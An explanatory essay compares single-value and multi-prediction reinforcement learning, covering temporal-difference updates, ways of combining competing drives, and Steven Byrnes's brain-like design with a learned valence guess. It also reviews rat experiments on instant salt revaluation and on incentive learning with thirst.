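# One value signal or many learned predictions of innate rewards

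## Rewards, predictions and the places where drives can be traded off

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions work best. The agent usually receives a single number, the reward, and tries to maximize its total over time. Animals don't obviously work like that. They need food, water, warmth, company and freedom from injury, and these needs often conflict.

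In some theories of the brain, and some AI designs modelled on it, a learned system predicts several innate signals, such as pain or the taste of salt, which hardwired circuitry or fixed code produces without any learning. A hardwired system then turns those predictions into a decision about what to do. Steven Byrnes's design for a brain-like AI, for example, has perhaps hundreds of such predictions. It is not obvious whether an agent of this kind has one value or many, or whether the tradeoffs among its drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, are made in its hardwired part or its learned part.

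There is support for both a single value signal and many. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) state the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of one number. But in their neuroscience chapter, they think an animal's brain is unlikely to contain a single master reward signal, and they treat the number as an abstraction that sums up the effect of many separate brain systems. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) favours many values more strongly, and links the advantages of modular learning agents to the old idea that a person consists of "multiple selves".

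### Reward, value and policy

Suppose a rat stands at a fork. The left passage leads to a food bowl. The right passage leads to a water spout, but the floor in front of the spout gives a mild electric shock.

Reward is a number that scores the present moment and drives learning. Suppose the rat gets a reward of 10 for eating, 16 for drinking, −8 for the shock and 0 for everything else, including walking. The rat's policy is how likely it is to take each available action in each situation. For example, part of its policy might be to turn left at the fork nine times in ten.

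A value function is a learned prediction of the reward still to come. Entering the left passage brings no reward, but it has a high value because food usually follows. Researchers write V(s) for the value of a state s, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in that state. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict, but they stress that agents choose actions by their value. A rat that chose by immediate reward alone would have no reason to prefer either turning.

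### The temporal-difference update

The rat could wait until each trip is over and then correct all its predictions against the outcome. Temporal-difference learning makes each correction one step later instead, with the next prediction standing in for an outcome that hasn't happened yet. For a single reward the update is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state the rat has just left, and s′ is the state it has just entered. V(s) and V(s′) are its current predictions for those states, and r is the reward the rat received on the step between them. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward one step further off counts for nine tenths as much. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far each correction moves V(s). The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V(s).

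The part in square brackets is the prediction error. It is the difference between the old prediction, V(s), and a better-informed one, r + γV(s′), which the rat can make only after taking the step.

In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every prediction starts at zero. On its first trip the rat goes left and eats, which ends the trip. The error for the left passage is 10, so the prediction for that passage rises from 0 to 5. On the second trip the rat learns about the fork, one step earlier, before it eats. It receives no reward when it steps from the fork into the passage, but the prediction for the passage is now 5. The error for the fork is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the fork's value rises to 2.25.

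With repetition, the value of the passage settles at 10 and that of the fork at 9, as long as the rat keeps turning left. If it always turned right, where the water and the shock add up to a reward of 8, the fork's value would settle at 7.2. A value function is always defined for a particular policy, so the fork's value depends on what the rat does next. Sutton and Barto report proofs that, for a fixed policy, the simple update above converges on the correct values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

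### The same update, several times over

Nothing in the update requires r to be the total of everything good and bad. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, a model of how animals adapt to hunger and thirst, run it once for each type of reward:

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + α [ rᵢ + γ Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) ]

The small i stands for food, water or pain. The rat now has three predictions for each place, and each step produces three prediction errors. It learns a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a scalar (one number).

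The difference shows up when conditions change. Suppose an experienced rat reaches the spout and finds it dry, but the shock is off as well. The rat had predicted 16 for water and −8 for pain, and both turned out to be 0. Separate learners register errors of −16 and +8 and correct both predictions. A learner that receives only the total registers an error of −8, and can't distinguish a dry spout with no shock from half the usual water with the usual shock.

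The signals needn't be rewards, either. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) describes Horde, an architecture for robots in which many learners work in parallel from a shared set of features. Each learner predicts its own sensor reading, over its own time scale and for its own policy. A robot can predict a reading that is neither good nor bad for it, and an animal could learn to predict when it will salivate.

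Separate predictions still depend on the policy the animal has followed. If the rat has always turned left, its water prediction at the fork is zero, so giving that prediction more weight when the rat is thirsty has no effect. The rat needs a water prediction for the right-hand passage, or for the action of turning right, and it can get one only by having gone there or from some other source of knowledge about what lies that way.

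### Three places to combine the drives

The rat can take only one turning, however many predictions it makes. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that an agent has to resolve the conflict among its drives somewhere between affordance (what the situation allows it to do) and action. It can do this in three main places.

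One place is before learning, where hardwired circuitry or fixed code adds up the rewards and the learner receives only the sum. Dulberg and colleagues describe a standard version from models of bodily regulation, which merges every bodily variable's distance from its set point into a single reward. In the example, the rat would learn that the left passage is worth 10 and the right passage 8, and it would go left. If it then became very thirsty, so that water counted double, a trip to the spout would yield a reward of 32 − 8 = 24, but the stored value of the right passage would still be 8. The rat would keep turning left until it went right by accident. One such trip is enough here, because it raises the stored value from 8 to 16, above the left passage's 10.

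Drives can also be traded off at the moment of choice. The rat learns to predict food, water and pain separately, and a combination rule turns the predictions into one ranking of the available actions. The simplest rule multiplies each prediction by a drive weight, which hunger or thirst can raise or lower, and adds up the results. When thirst doubles the weight on water, the total for the right passage rises to 24 and the rat turns right at once, with no new experience. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) makes the same observation about software agents. An agent with separate predictions can adopt new weights without further computation, whereas a conventional learner would have to go back through all its recorded experience. Computer scientists call the combination rule a scalarisation function, because it maps a vector to a scalar. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective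 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common scheme in which the agent applies the function to each action's vector of values and takes the action with the highest result.

Keeping objectives separate makes a difference when their weights change, as they do several times a day in an animal, or when the rule for combining them isn't a weighted sum. If the rule is a weighted sum with fixed weights, nothing is gained. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) cites a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that any such problem is equivalent to an ordinary problem with one reward. A rat whose thirst never changed would end up in the same place whether it added its rewards together before learning or learned to predict each one and added the predictions. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) identifies three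 scenarios in which reducing several objectives to one beforehand is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

The remaining option is to give each drive its own policy and have the policies compete for control of the body. If hunger's policy favours left and thirst's favours right, some procedure picks the winner, such as choosing the most urgent drive, following a fixed order of priority, or taking a vote. This can come close to combining predictions at choice. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) formally gives each objective its own Q-function and its own best action, but notes that a common way to settle on one action is to combine the Q-values.

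The outcome can be quite different if only each policy's top-ranked action reaches the final stage. If the shock is removed and a middle passage is added with food worth 7 and water worth 10, the hunger policy still selects the left passage, worth 10, and the thirst policy still selects the right, worth 16. Neither selects the middle, although its total of 17 is higher than both. Policies that pass on graded tendencies lose less information, but they still carry less than the predictions they are based on.

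### What "one value" could mean

"The agent has one value" might mean that the agent learns one number for each state or action. It might mean that a single number determines what the agent does, whatever it learns. Or it might mean only that the agent's choices fit one consistent ranking of the options. People who disagree about whether the brain has one value may have different claims in mind.

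A rat that adds its rewards before learning has one value in all three senses, at least once its learning has caught up with its needs. A rat that learns separate predictions combines them into one number only when it chooses. If the weights it gives those predictions change with thirst, it may rank the same options differently in the morning and the evening, so "consistent" has to mean consistent for a given state of the body.

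Competing policies may or may not produce choices that fit a stable ranking, depending on how conflicts between them are resolved. Under a strict order of priority (avoid pain, then drink, then eat), the rat's choices fit one even though it never computes an overall score. Under majority vote, they may not. If hunger ranks three passages A, B, C, thirst ranks them B, C, A, and pain avoidance ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three drives prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The rat's choices then form a cycle that no ranking fits.

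Consistent choices alone are therefore weak evidence about the mechanism that produces them. Dulberg and colleagues remark that it isn't clear whether the brain uses a common currency for these tradeoffs at all, and consistent behaviour would not settle the question.

### Where the exchange rate sits

The other question is about the exchange rate between drives, such as how strong a shock the rat will tolerate for a drink. Something in the agent must set this rate, even if only implicitly.

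If the agent adds its rewards before learning, the circuitry that computes the reward sets the rate at which drives trade off. But the value function keeps the rate that applied during learning, which can go out of date, as it did for the thirsty rat that kept turning left. If the agent combines predictions when it chooses, the drive weights largely set the rate. The scale of the signals also matters, because doubling every water reward has the same effect as doubling the weight on water once the rat has relearned its predictions. If policies compete, the procedure that picks the winner sets the rate, and there may be no number that corresponds to it.

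The exchange rate between drives need not be innate. Dulberg and colleagues suggest, as a next step for their software, adding another learning agent that would reweight the drives. Such an agent would combine the drives at the moment of choice but would still learn the exchange rate from experience.

Researchers can investigate whether an animal learns one value or many predictions by changing its bodily state and watching what it does before it experiences the outcome again. If the animal now wants the outcome more or less than before, the change is called revaluation. An immediate switch rules out a single stored value that only experience can update, but it doesn't prove that the animal keeps separate predictions. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that others have explained the same ability by planning, in which an animal uses its knowledge of what leads to what to work out the consequences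 afresh.

The same rule can give different results depending on whether it is applied before or after averaging. For example, a passage might give 10 of food and no water on half of all visits, and 10 of water and no food on the other half. A rule that counts only the worse-served need gives 5 when applied to the average predictions of 5 food and 5 water, but 0 when applied to each visit before averaging. A plain sum gives 10 in either order.

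Four questions, then, bring out how any particular agent handles its drives:

1. What does the agent predict: one overall reward, several rewards, or bodily signals that are not rewards at all?
2. What combines the predictions, and is that rule hardwired, learned or set by a designer?
3. At what point does the combination happen: before learning, at the moment of choice, or in a contest between policies?
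4. What changes when the rule changes: the agent's behaviour straight away, or only what it goes on to learn?

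## A brain-like design with hundreds of predictions and one verdict

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a model of the brain that mixes several of these arrangements. In this model, hardwired circuitry combines hundreds of learned predictions when the animal chooses. One of those predictions is already an estimate of how good things are overall, and the circuitry often passes that estimate along unchanged.

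The model is Byrnes's own hypothesis. He says it is what he currently believes, not a consensus among neuroscientists, who he says never have one. He first published it in 2022 and has revised it many times, most recently in June 2026. He thinks people may eventually build AI that works like a brain, and he wants to know how to give such an AI some motivations and not others.

### From a thought to a verdict

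Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains innate reactions whose wiring the genes largely fix. A decision passes back and forth between them:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat that candy". Byrnes calls this part of the brain the Thought Generator. By "thought" he means whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, including what the person sees, remembers and plans. Someone at a desk in Boston can't think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, but within such limits many thoughts are possible.
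2. Circuits called Thought Assessors, mostly in and around the striatum, each convert the thought into one number. One predicts a sweet taste, another goosebumps, another crying. Together the numbers make up what Byrnes calls a scorecard.
3. The Steering Subsystem applies hardwired rules to the scorecard, and to signals such as pain and hunger that reach it directly. It releases hormones, triggers reflexes and sets the valence, which is the overall verdict on the thought.
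4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and any action it includes goes ahead. If the valence is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another one.
5. The Steering Subsystem sends each Thought Assessor the value it should have predicted. The assessor uses the error to improve, and the Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

The design needs the scorecard because hardwired circuits can't recognise concepts that a person learns after birth. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, gives an example in the magazine Asterisk. If he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, he would feel ashamed, but no innate circuit can contain the concept "scientist". A Thought Assessor can link such concepts to an innate reaction by learning which patterns in the cortex tend to come before it.

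Byrnes compares the scorecard to a school report card. Every child gets grades for maths and English, but teachers have to learn how to grade the work. Similarly, everyone has a predictor for goosebumps but none for debt. Debt can still matter a great deal to someone, but only through the signals their Thought Assessors have learned to associate with it.

Byrnes presents all this in diagrams, but it is easy to write down as a formula. For a thought x and a bodily state b, the valence is:

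v = F( g(x), p₁(x), p₂(x), …, pₙ(x), b )

The p's are the learned predictions of particular signals, such as salt or goosebumps. F is the hardwired combination rule. The valence guess, g(x), is one Thought Assessor's prediction of v itself.

### The odd one out on the scorecard

Byrnes's design would be a standard case of an agent that learns a vector and combines it at the moment of choice, except that it also has g. An agent with only g would have one learned value. Because Byrnes's design has both the vector and g, the same tradeoff, such as between hunger and pain, can be represented both in F and in whatever g has learned.

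The valence guess also takes up much more of the brain than any of the other predictions. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes estimates that it occupies perhaps 20% of the extended striatum in rodents. The hundreds of bodily predictions share a relatively small area, so each gets a tiny fraction of one percent. He also thinks that the bodily predictions fade quickly when an outcome is more than a few steps away, whereas the valence guess extends much further. If so, long-term planning depends mostly on the valence guess, and the bodily predictions matter most for imminent outcomes.

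An earlier version of Byrnes's account claimed that the valence guess has no special role in the algorithm. He has since deleted that claim and now calls the guess centrally important. He still thinks he had a narrow point, but he found the wording more confusing than helpful. However, in a 2021 update to *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, which proposes splitting up an AI's reward, he wrote that the brain does more or less the same thing.

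In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes says he is describing only the brain's "main" reinforcement learning system, whose learned value function is the valence guess, an estimate of whether something is a good idea all things considered. He believes the brain also has a few narrow systems with their own learned value functions. One of them would control the details of movement, with a separate reward based on things like smoothness and low energy use.

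### Defer-to-predictor mode and override mode

Byrnes first explains how a prediction relates to a verdict using digestive enzymes, an example that doesn't involve good or bad. A Thought Assessor predicts how much enzyme the body will need. Most of the time the Steering Subsystem has no better information, so it orders the predicted amount (defer-to-predictor mode). In override mode, hardwired circuitry ignores the prediction and sets the amount itself. This happens if food is already in the mouth and there isn't enough enzyme, or if enzyme production has gone on for a long time and no food has come.

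Valence has the same kind of switch. In defer mode, the verdict copies the valence guess. In override mode, hardwired circuitry sets the verdict using the body's signals, the other entries on the scorecard, or both. Each signal has its own switch, so the brain can defer on valence while it overrides on goosebumps.

The mode also determines what the guess learns. The correction resembles the temporal-difference update:

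g(x) ← g(x) + α [ target − g(x) ]

In override mode, the target is the value that the hardwired circuitry has just set. In defer mode, it is the guess itself a fraction of a second later. While nothing changes, the earlier and later guesses are equal, so there is no error to learn from. When the animal notices something new and the guess changes, the newer guess corrects the older one. Over many repetitions, g comes to predict the next override, even one far in the future. If the next override is uncertain, g approaches its average value.

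The textbook update adds up rewards over time, but Byrnes's target is either the override or the next prediction, never their sum. He thinks this is closer to how brains work, partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad in memory as one that hurts for 20. That example isn't strong evidence. He acknowledges that a suitably complicated reward would let either version imitate the other, and he suspects that neither is right.

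### The sweater on the stairs

Byrnes's main example is fetching a sweater. He is downstairs and cold, and he thinks of putting on his cozy sweater, so he spends about thirty seconds walking upstairs and puts it on. The numbers that follow are invented, but the sequence is from Byrnes.

The thought "I'm getting my sweater" starts with a valence guess of +5, based on earlier sweaters. Nothing good has happened to his body yet, so the Steering Subsystem defers to the guess. The valence is therefore +5, and he keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch override the guess and set the valence at +8. The error is 3, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the guess for this thought rises to +6.5.

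The next time he is cold, the guess should be 6.5 from the first step. The correction doesn't have to move down the stairs over many trips, because he had the same thought in his head throughout. Byrnes uses this to explain how people can plan a vacation a month ahead, even though a month contains millions of third-of-a-second intervals.

While he is on the stairs, any tradeoff between warmth and effort is made in the learned guess. A tiring climb can count against the plan only if g has learned to take it into account. A reader asked Byrnes whether all the information that guides thinking in defer mode really comes from the learned part of the brain, even though it passes through the Steering Subsystem, and he replied that this was basically right.

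Suppose the wool sweater is warm but scratchy. Once it is on, and the system is in override mode, innate circuitry determines how much scratchiness cancels out how much warmth, and the old guess has no effect.

But g learned only from earlier verdicts, so its exchange rate between warmth and effort is a kind of average of what F produced in the past, across the bodily states he was in. People can feel hunger, thirst and cold, so these are part of the thought too, and g can learn that a sweater is good in winter and bad in a heatwave. It can't learn how a bodily state changes the value of things if that state is unlike any it has encountered.

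Byrnes doesn't actually believe in an all-or-nothing switch. He would bet on something like a weighted average:

v = (1 − w) g(x) + w h

Here h is the value that the hardwired circuitry would set on its own, and w is how far it overrides g. Suppose he steps on a drawing pin halfway up the stairs, so that h is −7 while g is still +5. If w is 0.25, the valence is +2 and he carries on to the wardrobe. If w is 0.5, the valence is −1 and he stops to look at his foot. So w partly determines how he weighs warmth against pain. Byrnes suggests that w changes from moment to moment but leaves open what sets it. Without knowing that, we can't tell how much of a given decision is innate.

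Override mode can rely entirely on learned inputs, so it doesn't always mean that the body has overruled something learned. Byrnes's example is lying alone in bed and laughing at a funny thought. The laughter is pleasant and the valence is an override, but nothing has happened outside his head. Learned predictions of arousal and calm set off the innate laughter circuit, which then sets the valence. He explains the behaviour of salt-deprived rats in a similar way, with innate circuitry that assigns positive valence to a learned prediction of salt.

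### Does choice need a common currency?

Byrnes thinks a single number is more or less unavoidable. A worm has to dig or swim, and either choice affects its energy, its salt level, its risk of injury and its chance of mating. He thinks the only practical way to make good decisions that account for the future is to measure all these effects on one scale of overall goodness.

He gives an even simpler case, which he admits is speculation. Some bacteria swim straight and occasionally tumble into a new direction, tumbling less when conditions are improving. He can't see how a bacterium could both find food and avoid toxins this way without merging its measurements of the two into one score.

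The bacterium could manage without a common scale by tumbling whenever toxin is rising and, if toxin isn't rising, tumbling whenever food is falling. No amount of food makes up for a rise in toxin under this rule, so the bacterium would leave plentiful food to escape a trace of toxin. Natural selection might well favour a rule that trades them off more gradually, but better performance wouldn't show that a common scale is necessary. Byrnes could reply that the tendency to tumble is itself the single score. In that case the claim is only that a body that can do one thing at a time needs one final signal to control it, which few people would dispute.

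A choice needs only a ranking. A rat that prefers food to water and water to rest can choose between them even if there is no fact about how much it prefers one to another. Learning requires more. Suppose that one passage always leads to water, and another leads to food half the time and only a place to rest the other half. The rat's ranking doesn't settle which passage is better, because that depends on how much better food is than water and water than rest. A valence guess that learns the average of uncertain future verdicts needs these amounts, so Byrnes has a better case for using a number in learning than in choice.

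Even so, separate averages combined at the fork would also work. The need to choose is a reason to produce a single verdict at the end, but not to store an overall value in advance. Byrnes needs other arguments for that, such as the longer reach of the valence guess.

Byrnes also thinks the brain compares many options one after another. The thoughts "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" are different patterns in the same neurons, so nobody can think both at full strength. He imagines a fish that is swimming left to its cave when it notices a path to the reef. For a moment its thought is "I'm swimming right to the reef". If that thought is worse than the old plan, the old plan comes back, and the fish may do no more than twitch to the right. A single number is convenient for this kind of comparison because the brain doesn't have to keep the earlier thought's whole scorecard while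 it considers the new one.

The rest of the case is about learning what to do. After a thought turns out well or badly, the brain has to make it more or less likely in future, by some definite amount. If the food prediction would strengthen a connection in the cortex and the pain prediction would weaken it, the connection can still change in only one direction. But this requires one figure per connection, not one for the whole brain. The narrow systems Byrnes allows for, such as the one that controls movement, already learn from their own rewards. He also thinks the brain can keep the good parts of a thought and replace the bad ones, which would require more than a single verdict on the whole thought.

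### A reader's proposal of separate value modules

A reader once suggested to Byrnes that evolution might instead have built several value systems at different times, each with its own reward, such as an old one for sugar and a later one for social status. The reader hoped that an AI could then learn from the higher values alone and ignore the more primitive ones.

Byrnes answered that anyone choosing between the couch and the gym has to do one or the other, so something has to weigh the considerations against each other. A single reward signal would do this, and he hadn't heard of another solution that made sense to him. He was willing to call the Thought Assessor for food a separate value system "of sorts", but thought this might be misleading.

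He added that a single reward needn't make an agent single-minded. If its reward is log(eating) + log(social status), each extra hour spent on one of them is worth less than the hour before. An agent with eight hours gets log 4 + log 4 = log 16 by giving four to each, but only log 7 by giving seven to eating and one to status, so it will divide its time.

This is a good answer to the worry that one drive would crowd out the rest, but it doesn't rule out separate modules, because competing policies also produce a single action.

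### One scale or two?

Some philosophers and psychologists have reached a similar view. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, says that scientists who study feelings increasingly accept valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions. On this view, people imagine their options, feel good or bad to some degree about each, and generally choose the one that feels best.

But Carruthers thinks "common scale" may be a better term. He says largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so there would be two quantities that the brain can compare and trade off, not a single line from bad through neutral to good. Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), treats valence as a function that assigns each thought one real number, so a thought with 7 units of good and 6 of bad has the same valence as one with 1 unit of good and nothing bad. An animal with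 two quantities could tell mixed feelings from near-indifference by valence alone, but an animal with Byrnes's single number would also need the rest of the scorecard.

Carruthers and Byrnes also use the word "valence" slightly differently. Carruthers means what makes a feeling pleasant or unpleasant, while Byrnes means what makes a thought motivating, and he thinks pleasantness is a different signal in the brain. For example, climbing the stairs for a sweater isn't pleasant, but the thought of doing it has positive valence in Byrnes's sense. Evidence for a shared scale of pleasantness therefore supports Byrnes's view only indirectly. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* reports one such piece of evidence from Carruthers's earlier work, that paracetamol affects both physical and social pain. This suggests that two kinds of badness have something in common, but it is little evidence of how the brain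 compares either of them with a good meal.

*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends the common-currency view but also lists critics' objections that some routes to action bypass value altogether and that different psychological systems don't share a currency. Carruthers accepts something like the first objection. He says that fear directly starts the body running or freezing, and that its valence is a separate effect of the same cause. Byrnes's Steering Subsystem can likewise trigger reflexes without a verdict on a thought. If there is a common currency, it applies to decisions but not to everything an animal does.

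Byrnes's version is hard to refute with evidence from behaviour, because he says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone dreads the dentist but goes anyway, some part of the thought, perhaps getting it over with, must have been motivating enough. Used this way, "valence" is just a name for whichever motivation prevailed. But Byrnes also claims that one real signal, carried by particular neurons, determines the outcome every time, and that claim could turn out to be false. He stresses that many systems all over the brain contribute to the signal.

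A single signal doesn't guarantee consistent choices. In Byrnes's view, valence belongs to thoughts, so going to the gym has no valence of its own. The thought "I'll keep my New Year's resolution" may be appealing while the thought "I'll go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" isn't, even though both are about the same trip. Whether a person goes can depend on which thought comes to mind. Such an agent has one value in the sense that one number controls what it does, but it may have no stable ranking of its options.

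### Why the two subsystems are not two agents

Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's desire to eat and desire for freedom both come from innate drives, which happen to conflict, much as they do in someone who is both hungry and sleepy. The striker may feel that the desire for freedom comes from reason instead. Byrnes uses this example to argue against seeing the Steering Subsystem as a bundle of primitive urges and the Learning Subsystem as the better self that tries to control them.

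He supports this by asking why the striker cares about freedom and not, for example, about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. One can ask why the striker cares about each answer in turn, and the questions end only at something that just feels good or bad. He makes the same point with MuZero, a game-playing AI. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would not start fighting for justice.

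A hunger striker may plan ahead and make public commitments in order to keep going, but nobody makes elaborate plans to weaken their own resolve so that they will eat. This difference needs explaining if both desires come from equally simple innate drives. Byrnes has rewritten his explanation several times, most recently in June 2026. His short answer is that such plans require people to think about themselves, and that people strongly associate thoughts of themselves with how they look to others. Those thoughts trigger social instincts such as pride, which then motivate the person to continue the strike.

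The argument is persuasive about where motivation starts, but it doesn't settle where the system weighs different rewards against each other. Two strikers with identical innate drives could have learned different things about what freedom would bring and who would admire them, so one might hold out a week longer than the other.

Byrnes goes further and says that neither subsystem is an agent. The Learning Subsystem can't sustain a thought unless the valence is high enough. The Steering Subsystem, which he describes as a relatively simple input-output machine, has no understanding of the world and no explicit goals. He prefers to compare the two to connected gears in one machine.

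Byrnes's test case is the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem". The Thought Assessors score this thought like any other, and the hardwired rules turn the scores into a verdict. The verdict may well be strongly positive, in which case the person goes ahead. The current rules produced that verdict from predictions of goosebumps, pain, pride and so on, so Byrnes says it is a misunderstanding of the model to see this as the Learning Subsystem outwitting the Steering Subsystem. Nothing in the rules protects them from being changed. After the operation, new rules would evaluate every later thought, and they might give a very different verdict on the operation.

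### The evidence so far

Byrnes doesn't claim to have proof and hasn't simulated his circuit, but he gives some general reasons for it. An animal that makes digestive enzymes before it eats will digest its food faster, so circuits that predict bodily needs would be useful. People also can't salivate or widen their pupils at will the way they can wiggle a thumb. He takes this as a sign that such reactions are trained by their own signals from the brainstem, not by the overall verdict that trains voluntary action.

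Byrnes's anatomical evidence is suggestive at best. Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) studied two small groups of cells in the amygdala, and Byrnes notes that the groups respond in very different circumstances and connect to different downstream cells, as separate Thought Assessors would. He also cites Heimer and colleagues (2008), who describe the outputs from some of the relevant regions as extremely diffuse. Byrnes would expect this if hundreds of cell groups each connected to their own target, but diffuse outputs are compatible with many other wiring plans.

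Marblestone also cites supporting work from other laboratories. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn. Catherine Dulac's group has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. Marblestone points out that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

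These findings fit a complex innate system that trains many learners. They bear much less on whether everything then comes together in one verdict, or how much of that verdict is copied from a learned guess. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

Byrnes has also taken back several of his earlier claims. In 2024 he marked *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, his 2020 article on the salt experiment, as deprecated, saying it had "lots of mistakes and confusions". He deleted a discussion of the loops between the cortex and the striatum because most of it was wrong. He stopped using a finding about differences among dopamine neurons as evidence after Nathaniel Daw convinced him that it had another explanation.

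He still thinks a separate prediction of salt most likely caused the rats' change of behaviour in the salt experiment. But he says the valence guess alone could have produced it, if the rats had already learned from ordinary life that salty food is good when they are slightly short of salt. He considers such experiments an annoyingly indirect way to learn about the brain, and would rather trace which neurons connect to which, or see what an animal does when someone stimulates or destroys them.

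## Rats that revalue salt at once and sugar water only after experience

Two sets of rat experiments bear on whether the exchange rate between drives is hardwired or learned, and they at first seem to contradict each other. In the first, rats rush to a signal for salt the first time their bodies seem to be short of it, even though they have always found that salt disgusting. In the second, thirsty rats show special interest in a lever that used to produce sugar water only if they have already drunk sugar water while thirsty.

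### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put twelve rats in a cage where metal levers slid out of the walls as signals. Pressing the levers had no effect. One lever came out with its own sound, and a few seconds later a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as the sea, and rats don't usually drink water that salty by choice. Another lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

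After at least fifty pairings of lever and taste, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. But they approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain's signals of severe salt shortage. Laboratory rats get enough salt in their food, so this state should have been new to them. The next day the levers came out again but no liquid followed, so the rats could not discover that the salt now tasted good.

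The first time the salt lever appeared after the injections, the rats approached it within seconds, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't rise, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections hadn't just made all levers more exciting. Most of the rats also licked their lips and paws at the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes nice.

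Later that day the rats received the salt water again and now liked it, but this didn't make them any keener on the lever than they already were. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they were much less drawn to the lever, even though they had enjoyed the 9% solution the last time they tasted it.

Millidge and colleagues point out that an ordinary temporal-difference learner couldn't revalue the salt at once, because it would have to taste the salt in the new state first.

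The rats' return to avoidance is weaker evidence for a hardwired rule than their first switch. They had learned over dozens of trials that this salt was nasty when their salt levels were normal, so a learner whose values depend on bodily state would avoid it again without any such rule. Only the first switch is hard to explain by learning, because it happened in a state the rats had never experienced.

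### Why the rats must have predicted salt in particular

Suppose a rat had stored only a value of −5 for the salt lever. A lever that came before a mild shock could have the same value. When its body ran short of salt, the rat could not tell from these values which lever to approach and which to keep avoiding. The brain therefore needs a prediction of salt itself, separate from how bad the salt was.

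Robinson and Berridge reach a similar conclusion. They think that the lever brought back a sensory memory of saltiness, and that the brain worked out afresh how attractive this was, given the state of the body. They use a formula from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues:

V = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the signal, and κ (kappa) represents the animal's current bodily state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value stays the same. If salt shortage raises log κ to 5, a learned reward of −2 becomes +3.

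The formula adds the effect of need because multiplying −2 by any positive weight would have changed only how repulsive the lever was. The bonus must also apply only to signals for salt. Otherwise, the lever that predicted nothing would have risen from 0 to 5, and the rats would have gone to that one too.

Robinson and Berridge did not include a control lever paired with an equally unpleasant taste that contained no salt, such as something very bitter. If rats short of salt had also rushed to that lever, the case for a specific prediction would be weaker.

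### Thirst that makes no difference

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the original sugar-water experiments, which Dickinson and Dawson published in 1988 and 1989. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action earning sugar water and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them without rewards, so the rats could rely only on what they already knew.

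The thirsty rats pressed the lever more if it had earned them sugar water than if it had earned them pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. Without that experience, what the lever had produced made no difference. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to consume something in a particular bodily state to learn how good it is in that state.

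Lopez and colleagues tested whether the same holds when thirst goes down. For six days, 32 rats alternated between days with free access to water and days after 22.5 hours without it. Half tried a new sweet or starchy drink on their thirsty days, and half on days when they weren't thirsty. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Finally, half of each group had free access to water again, and every rat spent 30 minutes with a lever that no longer did anything.

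| When the rat first tried the drink | State at the test | Presses, as % of last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

Only the rats that had already tried the drink while not thirsty pressed less. Each group had eight rats, and the differences among the other three groups weren't statistically reliable, so the 107% doesn't show that a lack of thirst made rats press more.

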